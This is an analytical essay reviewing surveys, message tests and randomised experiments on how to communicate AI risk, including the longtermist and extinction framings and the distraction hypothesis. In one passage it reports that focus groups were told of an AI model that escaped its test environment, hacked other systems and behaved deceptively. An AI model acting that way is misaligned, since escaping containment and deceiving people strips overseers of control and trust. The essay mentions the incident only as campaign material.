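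Doubt about whether anyone can help the future may matter too. In another of these studies, people who were more certain that present efforts could reduce future threats also cared more about future generations. This is a correlation, and people who became more certain after reading an expert estimate did not become correspondingly more concerned. The paper still concludes from all six studies that greater certainty increases concern.

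### Legal protection

People give much more favourable answers in surveys about law. Martínez and Winter (2023) draw on several studies in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* to conclude that both legal experts and ordinary people broadly favour far stronger legal protection for the distant future and believe that the law can provide it. They found this agreement across genders, cultures and political views.

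Their earlier survey covered more than 500 legal academics, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations*. *Paper summary*, a forum post about the survey, reports that about 74% at least somewhat agreed that law can help people more than a century from now, and about 41% thought it could help people a thousand years from now. These answers show what the academics think law can do, but not how much they would sacrifice to help future people.

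In *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) asked the national sample of 1,000 about 20 measures. At least 69.9% supported each one, and a majority of Republicans backed every measure except a bill to shift from fossil fuels to renewable energy. The researchers had picked the 20 most popular measures from a pilot list of 50, although only two of the 50 had failed to reach majority support. The list included easier access to polling stations, a retirement age of 75 for federal judges and a lower cost of living, and people have many reasons to want these that are unrelated to future generations. A campaign therefore can't learn from these results whether mentioning future generations adds to a measure's support.

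### Does changing people's concern change anything else?

People who care more about the far future support these measures more. In the same survey, the committed minority averaged 4.92 on a six-point scale and everyone else averaged 4.29, a gap of 0.65 standard deviations. But the committed minority may differ in many other ways, such as general kindness or trust in government. To test whether concern for the far future causes this support, researchers have to raise that concern in a randomly chosen group and see whether support increases.

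Syropoulos, Law and Young did this with four pages of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* or the first ten minutes of one of his lectures. Law, Gittle and colleagues used a thought experiment from the book. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path where a child would later walk, and read that the harm matters equally whether the child comes in a week or in a century. They then read three longtermist principles and wrote about what they could do for future people.

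The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, it means that a randomly chosen person in the treated group would score higher than a randomly chosen person in the control group only about 56% of the time.

| Experiment | Material | Concern for future people | Policy support or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syropoulos and colleagues, 1,033 people | Book pages | 0.21 | Legal reform: 0.06, not significant |
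| Same experiment | Lecture | 0.43 | Legal reform: 0.30 |
| Syropoulos and colleagues, 969 people | Book pages and written reflection | 0.09, not significant | Donation: 0.21 |
| Same experiment | Lecture | 0.21 | Donation: 0.19 |
| Syropoulos and colleagues, 844 people | Lecture, compared with another philosophy lecture | 0.23 | Effort for charity: no difference |
| Law, Gittle and colleagues, 975 people in an online pilot | Broken glass | 0.21 | Future-generations measures: 0.21 |
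| Law, Gittle and colleagues, 1,004 people in a national sample | Broken glass | 0.32 | Future-generations measures: 0.06, not significant |

Concern rose in six of the seven comparisons. Some of that rise probably comes from people repeating what they have just read, since the questionnaire asks about the principles the material teaches. The results in the last column are more useful to a campaigner but much less consistent. In the national sample, concern rose more than in the pilot, but support for the measures barely changed. Pooling the two broken-glass experiments gives an effect on support of 0.13, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

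The donation result is the best evidence that longtermist arguments can affect behaviour. Participants decided how much of a possible $10 prize to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity whose purpose the lecture had just recommended. In another task, participants could earn money for the same charity by finding particular numbers on a screen. People randomly assigned to watch MacAskill did no more of this work than people assigned to watch another philosophy lecture. Syropoulos and colleagues point out that people with stronger longtermist beliefs did more of it, and infer that the lecture had an indirect effect by strengthening those beliefs. But they did not randomly assign beliefs, and more conscientious people might both hold stronger longtermist beliefs and work harder.

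The lecture significantly increased support for legal protection of people living 1,000 or more years from now, but not of people living 100 years from now. A campaign that warns of AI disaster within decades mostly needs to increase support for protecting the nearer group.

Climate research has had similar problems. Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) noted that people who feel responsible for future generations tend to act in more environmentally friendly ways, but that experiments had been less conclusive. One 2024 experiment, covered in Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024), found that thinking about future generations increased people's willingness to make sacrifices, except among men. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from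 a person in the future, or a letter written as if by their own future child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

### The comparison missing for AI

None of these experiments showed some people an AI message about extinction and others an AI message about future generations, then compared their support for the same policy, so the research can't settle the disagreement between Alexander and MacAskill. It shows that many people think future generations matter. But someone can believe this and still become no more worried about AI when a message mentions future generations, perhaps because the prospect of their own death already worried them enough, or because they don't think AI is dangerous.

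A good experiment would randomly assign people to four versions of the same appeal for AI safety tests. The first would only describe the policy. The second would add that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone alive, and the third that it could ruin the lives of people born long after us. The fourth would include both sentences. Comparing the second and third versions would show which reason works better alone, and comparing the second and fourth would show whether mentioning future generations adds anything once people have heard about extinction. A fifth version could mention grandchildren instead of the distant future. Everyone would report how worried they are about AI and whether they support the policy, and would be invited to sign a real petition.

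The third version would need careful wording. If AI killed everyone, there would be no later generations to suffer, so a message about ruined future lives describes a different disaster from a message about extinction. To keep the disaster the same, the researchers could describe extinction in both messages, stressing the people who would die in one and the people who would never be born in the other. That would test the moral reason more cleanly, but the longtermist message would be less natural, since many readers may not think that never being born harms anyone.

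The test would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or about 6,300 for the four main versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.06 in the national broken-glass experiment would take more than 4,000 per group. If a small study found no difference, that would not show that the versions have the same effect.

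## Forced choices between messages about jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025, three organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation asked 1,063 Americans to choose between 18 short messages about AI risk, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. They did not test messages about future generations.

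The authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI. They count themselves as part of the AI safety community and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to play down the risk of extinction. But they did have a strategy to defend, because they argue that campaigners should build public pressure around everyday harms, and they present the test as validation of that argument.

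### From picks to scores

The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each question showed four messages chosen at random from the 18, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages were most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Because respondents have to choose, they can't rate every worthy-sounding message highly, as they may have done in the Rethink Priorities ratings.

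Each person answered 15 questions, which makes 15,945 sets of four messages, or 63,780 showings. Each message therefore appeared about 3,540 times, and a typical respondent saw it three or four times. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. The counts in this table are invented:

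| Message | Times shown | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3,540 | 1,240 | 532 | 708 ÷ 3,540 = 0.20 |
| Extinction | 3,540 | 620 | 1,328 | −708 ÷ 3,540 = −0.20 |

Scores run from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to 1, for a message always picked as best. Every set produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the 18 scores must average about zero however people feel about AI. Suppose one respondent would sign a petition after reading any of the messages, and another would sign after reading none of them. If both rank the messages in the same order, MaxDiff cannot distinguish them. Extinction messages can therefore rank last and still raise concern, which they have done in randomised experiments.

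A message's score also depends on which messages it is compared with. If the researchers had replaced the three jobs messages with weaker ones, extinction would have scored higher even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

A low average also doesn't rule out a keen minority, which is the group that matters to a recruiter. In the invented example, people still picked the extinction message 620 times as the best of four, and those picks could come from a fairly small group who chose it almost every time they saw it.

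### A less tidy ranking than the summary suggests

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete, immediate risks beat abstract ones. But weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health, even though few Americans have experience of such weapons and many know someone with a mental illness. The researchers suspect that worries about global security raised the weapons scores. That is plausible, but it would mean that a catastrophic danger can compete with everyday harms when people find it believable.

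In the detailed results, extinction ranked worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract nevertheless puts existential risk last "across all demographics", and the think tank Centre for Future Generations repeats the claim in its online summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*. The oldest respondents were the most responsive to messages about children and jobs, and messages about weapons appealed mainly to them and to Trump voters.

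Each message was shown about 3,540 times, so sampling error is a minor concern. A bigger concern is that only three sentences represent each theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it accounts for the theme's poor result. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. Three different sentences about extinction might have done better or worse. The children's messages varied least, so a campaign that picks that theme is less likely to choose a weak message.

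In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs could therefore be the most compelling of the four and still lead readers to retrain rather than protest. The survey did not record what anyone did afterwards.

### Other campaign tests and their sponsors

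In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about AI harms. The Lab's director asked for funding in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and the Lab has said in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that its research could help a future AI safety movement. The figures below come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with other harms.

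| Harm | US ranking, October 2025 | UK willingness to act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not included | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children | Second of six | Not included |
| Relationships | Not included | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

Extinction came last in both countries even though the studies used different methods and rival messages, so the result is less likely to be a product of MaxDiff or of three badly written sentences. Jobs did best in the American survey but came well behind environmental harm in Britain. The founder's explanation is that worry does not always lead to action, which fits what the American focus groups said about jobs.

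The British scores seem to be scaled so that the best-performing harm gets 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it performed far worse than the environment, but does not show whether reading about extinction made people more willing to act than reading nothing. Over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but that total does not show which harms led them to sign.

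The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Extinction may frighten people without giving them anyone to be angry with. However, the link between anger and action is only a correlation, and people who already wanted regulation may have been angrier.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, measured how far American voters agreed with rival statements about AI. One of the two most popular statements was that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and installs a rich elite. Voters split almost evenly, 32% to 31%, on a claim by the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation to ourselves, our children and our future. His claim shows that an appeal to future generations can be an argument for building AI faster. Each statement combines several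 ideas, so the percentages don't show which ones voters liked or disliked.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises on communication, is mostly concerned with bias and marginalised communities. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and towards how people can design AI to serve the public. This is nearly the opposite of the American MaxDiff result, in which stating the risk worked best for jobs and children. The advice may still suit the institute's purpose, since showing people that AI can be made fairer is a different task from getting them to demand safety tests.

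Firms that advise business are also testing arguments about AI. The consultancy Teneo surveyed 2,004 British adults and 102 Members of Parliament for a report subtitled "Winning the AI Argument in the UK". Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) used a randomised trial in *Persuasion with Precision* to test which arguments about AI shift attitudes. The public may therefore hear campaigners' best message alongside an equally well-tested reply.

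### Fear of death, or disbelief?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of death. They have a poor intuition for exponential growth, so AI improving itself at an accelerating rate seems unrealistic to them. They also struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that these ideas come from other fields and that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to messages about AI.

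The argument about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that thinking about our own death makes us anxious, and that we protect ourselves by holding on more tightly to our self-esteem and our culture's view of the world. Someone who feels threatened by an extinction message might therefore dismiss it. The theory has been tested in many experiments, but its replication record is mixed. In Many Labs 4, more than a dozen laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which thinking about death had made Americans defend their country more strongly, and they did not find the effect again. Supporters of the theory disputed the analysis. One failed replication does not refute the theory, but it makes the theory a weak basis for predicting how voters will react to a sentence about AI.

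The theory also fits the ranking poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, but they did better than messages about inequality, which don't.

Difficulty grasping exponential growth is a more plausible reason for people to reject a detailed forecast than a single sentence. Readers can understand the claim that AI could kill everyone without following a growth curve, though they might find it less likely if they underestimate how fast AI could improve.

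The argument about personal experience draws on research into memory. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but this doesn't show how much they will do about it. Extinction would include the reader, but it lacks a familiar example. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which reports an experiment with stories about AI harms, suggests that a writer can partly make up for this. Stories with an identifiable victim raised concern more, and a statistical analysis attributed the effect to their vividness. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, which is not an everyday harm.

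Another, simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which the public considered catastrophic AI risks unlikely. The difference matters to campaigners because stronger evidence of danger should help if people are merely sceptical, but might make them more defensive if they are protecting themselves from the thought of death.

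Focus groups from the summer of 2026 point towards scepticism. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of sessions with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which parts of a message they like. The script began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

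In July, the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped seeing talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

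This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants. But the result makes sense, because an example of AI escaping human control is more relevant to people who doubt this could happen than a billionaire's opinion. It also means that the October 2025 ranking may already be out of date, because respondents answered before the incident.

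### What Google searches can show

Trippenbach and colleagues support their case with worldwide Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when prominent researchers and company leaders signed a statement on the risk, but stayed low overall. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park later that year had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more after news reports of suicides linked to chatbots, and most of all in August 2025, after reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", previously near zero, increased at the same time.

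The timing suggests that a specific tragedy can make people think about regulation. However, people search for a news story for many reasons, and journalists may have mentioned regulation in their coverage of the tragedy. Google Trends also scales every chart to its highest point, so one large peak can make ordinary interest look close to zero. Someone worried about extinction might never search for "AI extinction", because the phrase is more natural for researchers than for the public.

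Searches for "AI extinction" also rose in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this as a side effect of the suicide coverage rather than separate interest in extinction. They may be right, but if reports about suicide led some people to look up extinction, that would support their hope that near-term concerns can lead people towards catastrophic ones.

Low search interest also does not show that concern has fallen. The founder quoted above claims the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic staff, describe this concern as steady at about 60%.

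### From children's chatbots to catastrophic risk

These authors consider a campaign about jobs or children only a partial success if it leads to new rules for schools and chatbots but not for the most powerful AI systems. Their plan depends on rules that cover more than the concerns that prompted them. For example, public anger about a teenager's death could lead to required safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could then use the same powers and institutions to address catastrophic risks.

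They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. They also think some people will be easier to mobilise than others. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents saw 15 pairs of opposing statements and marked where their view fell between the two in each pair. The researchers combined related answers into fewer scales and sorted people into 20 groups with a clustering algorithm. They picked out five groups whose members were more worried about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and more inclined to civic action.

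The paper concentrates on two of the five groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry about their jobs and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians" are richer, slightly older and socially progressive, and 60% of them say there is not enough regulation of AI. The concern and civic activity of these groups are to be expected, since the researchers selected them partly for those traits. The message test was a separate survey of Americans four months later. Its published results are broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and vote rather than by these groups, so they don't show that either group prefers messages about jobs to messages about extinction. World Guardians are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, so they would be an obvious audience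 for a longtermist message, but none of the 18 messages had that theme.

Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies and tools, asked people about 16 AI concerns and found one strongly dominant factor, meaning that people who worried more about one concern usually worried more about the rest. This makes a broad coalition easier to imagine. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that making a parent more worried about chatbots will make that parent more worried about extinction.

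The founder offers some examples from politics. In Britain, the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on social media, helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which Parliament and the regulator have since extended. California's privacy law became a model for about 20 states. These cases show that a narrow scandal can lead to a broad law that keeps growing, but both laws grew to cover more of the same kind of harm. Going from children's online safety to AI that escapes human control is a bigger step.

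California also passed a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI in the same 2025 session. The founder takes this as a sign that the machinery for regulating AI is developing, but it could equally mean that catastrophic risk needed its own law. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a law that requires only the first kind of test may never lead to the second. The founder calls the overlap between the two kinds of rules the least proven part of the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, or provoke organised opposition.

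The Engagious sessions may offer the strongest support for their plan. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", and all three would also apply to catastrophic risks. If this holds more widely, a campaign for those measures does not need to convince everyone that extinction is possible. Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, so naming the measure may matter as much as choosing which harm to emphasize.

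### The case for saying it outright

Some campaigners lead with extinction anyway. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the kind of message people will dismiss. But Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to developing AI that far surpasses humans, and such a drastic policy is hard to justify without mentioning the danger it is meant to prevent. A government could respond to complaints about chatbots and lost jobs by protecting children and retraining workers while companies kept building superhuman AI.

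Extinction messages may also work best with a small audience. ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Its founder credits warnings of catastrophe but advises against using them with the general public. A lobbyist can answer a politician's objections in a meeting, while survey respondents see only a one-line message. Without a comparison group, we can't know how many parliamentarians would have signed after hearing about children or jobs, but a poor average score among 1,063 Americans is weak evidence that ControlAI chose the wrong pitch for Parliament.

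Alexander advised philosophers whose real motive is longtermist to say so, and the same advice could apply to an organisation that fears extinction but talks to parents about chatbots. Opponents could present its campaign as a front, and parents who felt misled might leave. The Engagious script avoids some of this risk by starting with current harms and then stating the catastrophic danger openly. MaxDiff cannot test that approach because it compares messages individually.

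## Randomised experiments with news about extinction and immediate harms

Some critics accept the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI ending humanity makes people less concerned about present harms. They fear that governments will neglect those harms too. A ranking like the one by Trippenbach and colleagues can't test this hypothesis.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in total. The results mostly count against it, though less firmly than the title suggests, and they concern only one of several kinds of distraction that critics have in mind.

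### What the critics claim

Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that attention should go to harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse AI companies of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. In the summer of 2023, company executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that, in Hanna and Bender's view, hinted at theoretical apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones.

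The argument is mainly about power and resources. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and legislators' attention. In the magazine *Noema* that year, Blake Richards and three co-authors described how this could happen: people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same issue.

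This could happen without any member of the public becoming less worried about bias. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between two applicants even if its staff care about both, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. An experiment on ordinary readers tests whether extinction news makes them rate immediate harms as less serious. That is an important part of the hypothesis, but probably not the part Hanna and Bender care about most.

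### Five headlines and three questions

In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

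The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All of them came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but the samples may still have differed from each country's population in age, education or familiarity with technology.

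Participants rated extinction risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The capability question is ambiguous. Someone who believes that AI could help a terrorist design a lethal virus, but that nobody will use it that way, could give a high answer to the second half of the question and a low one to the first. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after Study 1 and asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2. In Study 3 they used all three measures, with capability on both a five-point and a ten-point scale.

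Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms well above extinction risks on capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally on impact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed their paper, objects that the answers only show that people think extinction is less likely. The objection is fair because none of the three questions measured how worried people are, and someone may worry more about a 5% chance of dying than about the near certainty of reading fake news. Anyone who expects a catastrophe in 15 years should also give a low answer to a question about the next ten.

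The impact ratings are hard to take literally, because they would mean that people think a catastrophe for humanity matters about as much as job losses or misinformation. Perhaps many participants choose a number near the top of the scale for anything serious. If so, the scale may be too crude to detect changes in how bad people think the worst outcomes would be.

Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, and found that answers about extinction formed a separate cluster from answers about immediate harms. But Clearer Thinking's survey of 16 AI concerns found one dominant factor. The two results are compatible, because people who worry more about AI in general could still distinguish between the two kinds of danger.

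Alarming headlines about extinction made it seem more plausible, but the effect was modest given that participants read five of them in a row. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up by one point and the rest not changing. On the ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31, which is a smaller share of the scale and could more easily have been due to chance.

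### Sixty-nine predictions

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data: 18 for the first study, 27 for the second and 24 for the third. Registration prevents researchers from choosing their hypotheses after seeing the results, but testing so many raises the chance of false positives.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so about one in 20 tests of a nonexistent effect will be significant by chance. If all 69 of Hoes and Gilardi's hypotheses were false and the tests were independent, three or four would be significant by chance on average, and the probability of at least one would be 97%.

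Adjusted p-values compensate for this. The crudest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so 0.02 becomes 0.48 in a study with 24 hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi's adjustment was less strict and raised a p-value of 0.02 in Study 3 to 0.22. It left the two five-point results on extinction significant, at under 0.005 and 0.01, but raised the p-value of the ten-point result from 0.04 to 0.25.

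Adjusting p-values makes researchers less likely to report an effect that does not exist. This is a sensible precaution in most research, where researchers usually hope to find an effect. In a test of the distraction hypothesis, however, the reassuring result is no effect, and a stricter standard makes that result easier to report. Judging whether extinction news does harm therefore requires looking at the size and uncertainty of the estimates as well as the adjusted p-values.

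For immediate harms, the table shows the difference between people who read extinction headlines and people who read none, so a negative number would support the distraction hypothesis. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published effects and unadjusted p-values. Where the article rounds a p-value to 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with it.

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p |
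|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | Under 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

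Six of the seven effects are positive. If anything, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. Alarming news about a technology may make people more suspicious of it generally. The headlines may also have made AI seem powerful, and the capability question partly measures how powerful people think it is. Since the control group read nothing, any five headlines about AI might have had some of the same effect.

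*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that extinction headlines seem "to clearly increase" concern about immediate harms, and calls the finding "rather definitive". The table doesn't support that confidence, because only the rise in Study 1 is significant after adjustment and the impact result from Study 2 is in the opposite direction.

### What the null result rules out

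The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the largest effect in the table, and it is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its adjusted p-value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi could have called the fall significant if the p-value had been 0.049, though the evidence would have been practically the same.

A better reason to doubt the fall is that it did not reappear in Study 3, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. This null result is compatible with no effect, but also with small effects in either direction. We can estimate the range of these effects from the two published numbers. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples, is about 0.11 / 0.755 = 0.146. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard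 errors, or about 0.285 points, on each side of the estimate, and so runs from about −0.18 to 0.40.

Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.18 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, on a scale from 1 to 10. The same headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause extinction by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Study 3 should have detected a distraction effect as large as that, but it could have missed one half the size.

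Whether such a small fall matters is a question of judgement. A researcher could decide in advance on the smallest fall worth worrying about, then check whether the interval excludes it. Study 3's interval would exclude a fall of 0.2 points but not one of 0.1.

The impact estimates from Studies 2 and 3 are 0.53 points apart. If both studies were measuring the same effect, a gap that large would occur by chance at most about once in a hundred times, so something else may have differed. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 also rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. Extinction news might make one kind of harm look less important without affecting the rest, or it might affect Britons differently from Americans. An average weighted towards the more precise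 study gives a fall of around 0.15 points or a little more. That average means little when the studies disagree so much, but it is a reason not to treat the effect on perceived impact as known to be zero.

Hoes and Gilardi write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, which is a fair reading of the table. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems. Both statements are more cautious than the paper's title.

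Rating scales may also be poorly suited to detecting distraction, because a person can rate both extinction and bias 8 out of 10 without having to choose between them, as they would when dividing $20 between campaigns against each. The experiments also asked participants to rank AI's outcomes and to rate the importance of other social issues, which would come closer to measuring priorities, but the article's main text does not report those results.

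It also gives no estimate of the reverse effect, whether news about immediate harms makes people less concerned about extinction. A commenter under the blog post pointed out that a finding in one direction does not imply the same finding in the other. The answer matters to campaigners because Trippenbach and colleagues recommend building support around jobs and children first, in the hope that it extends to catastrophic risks. That strategy could backfire if headlines about chatbots and children made extinction seem less important. Hoes and Gilardi's design can test this because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated extinction risks.

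### Funders, journalists and legislators

By February 2024, when the first experiment began, the control group had lived through a year of headlines about AI and extinction, and many had probably seen films about dangerous AI. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that focus group participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek* in response to the story of an AI that had escaped its test environment. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who already knew the idea. If earlier coverage had reduced everyone's concern about bias, a comparison between the groups would not show it, because the control group's concern would have fallen too.

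*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against the idea that news about extinction distracts individuals from immediate harms. But it says the findings leave open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. On these effects, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

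The evidence about institutions is observational, because researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to a year of news about extinction. Much of it comes from 2023, when interest in extinction risk surged after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the May statement on extinction risk.

Biden's executive order of October 2023, the main American AI policy of that year, does not look like a product of distraction. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement alongside more catastrophic dangers, and Buolamwini praised it as comprehensive. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, interference in elections and other immediate concerns. The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects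 related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That may be true, but one would expect them to say the same if existential risk had crowded those harms out.

Funding for work on immediate harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work focused on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 awards may partly reflect earlier priorities.

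A writer who works in AI governance, and who is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, compared Google searches about existential risk with searches for 14 topics, advocates and organisations connected with present harms. After adjusting for general interest in AI, the writer found that ten of the 14 associations could not be distinguished from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, searches for copyright fell by about the same amount, and searches for "AI ethics" fell slightly. The method assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and the writer acknowledged that the evidence is weak.

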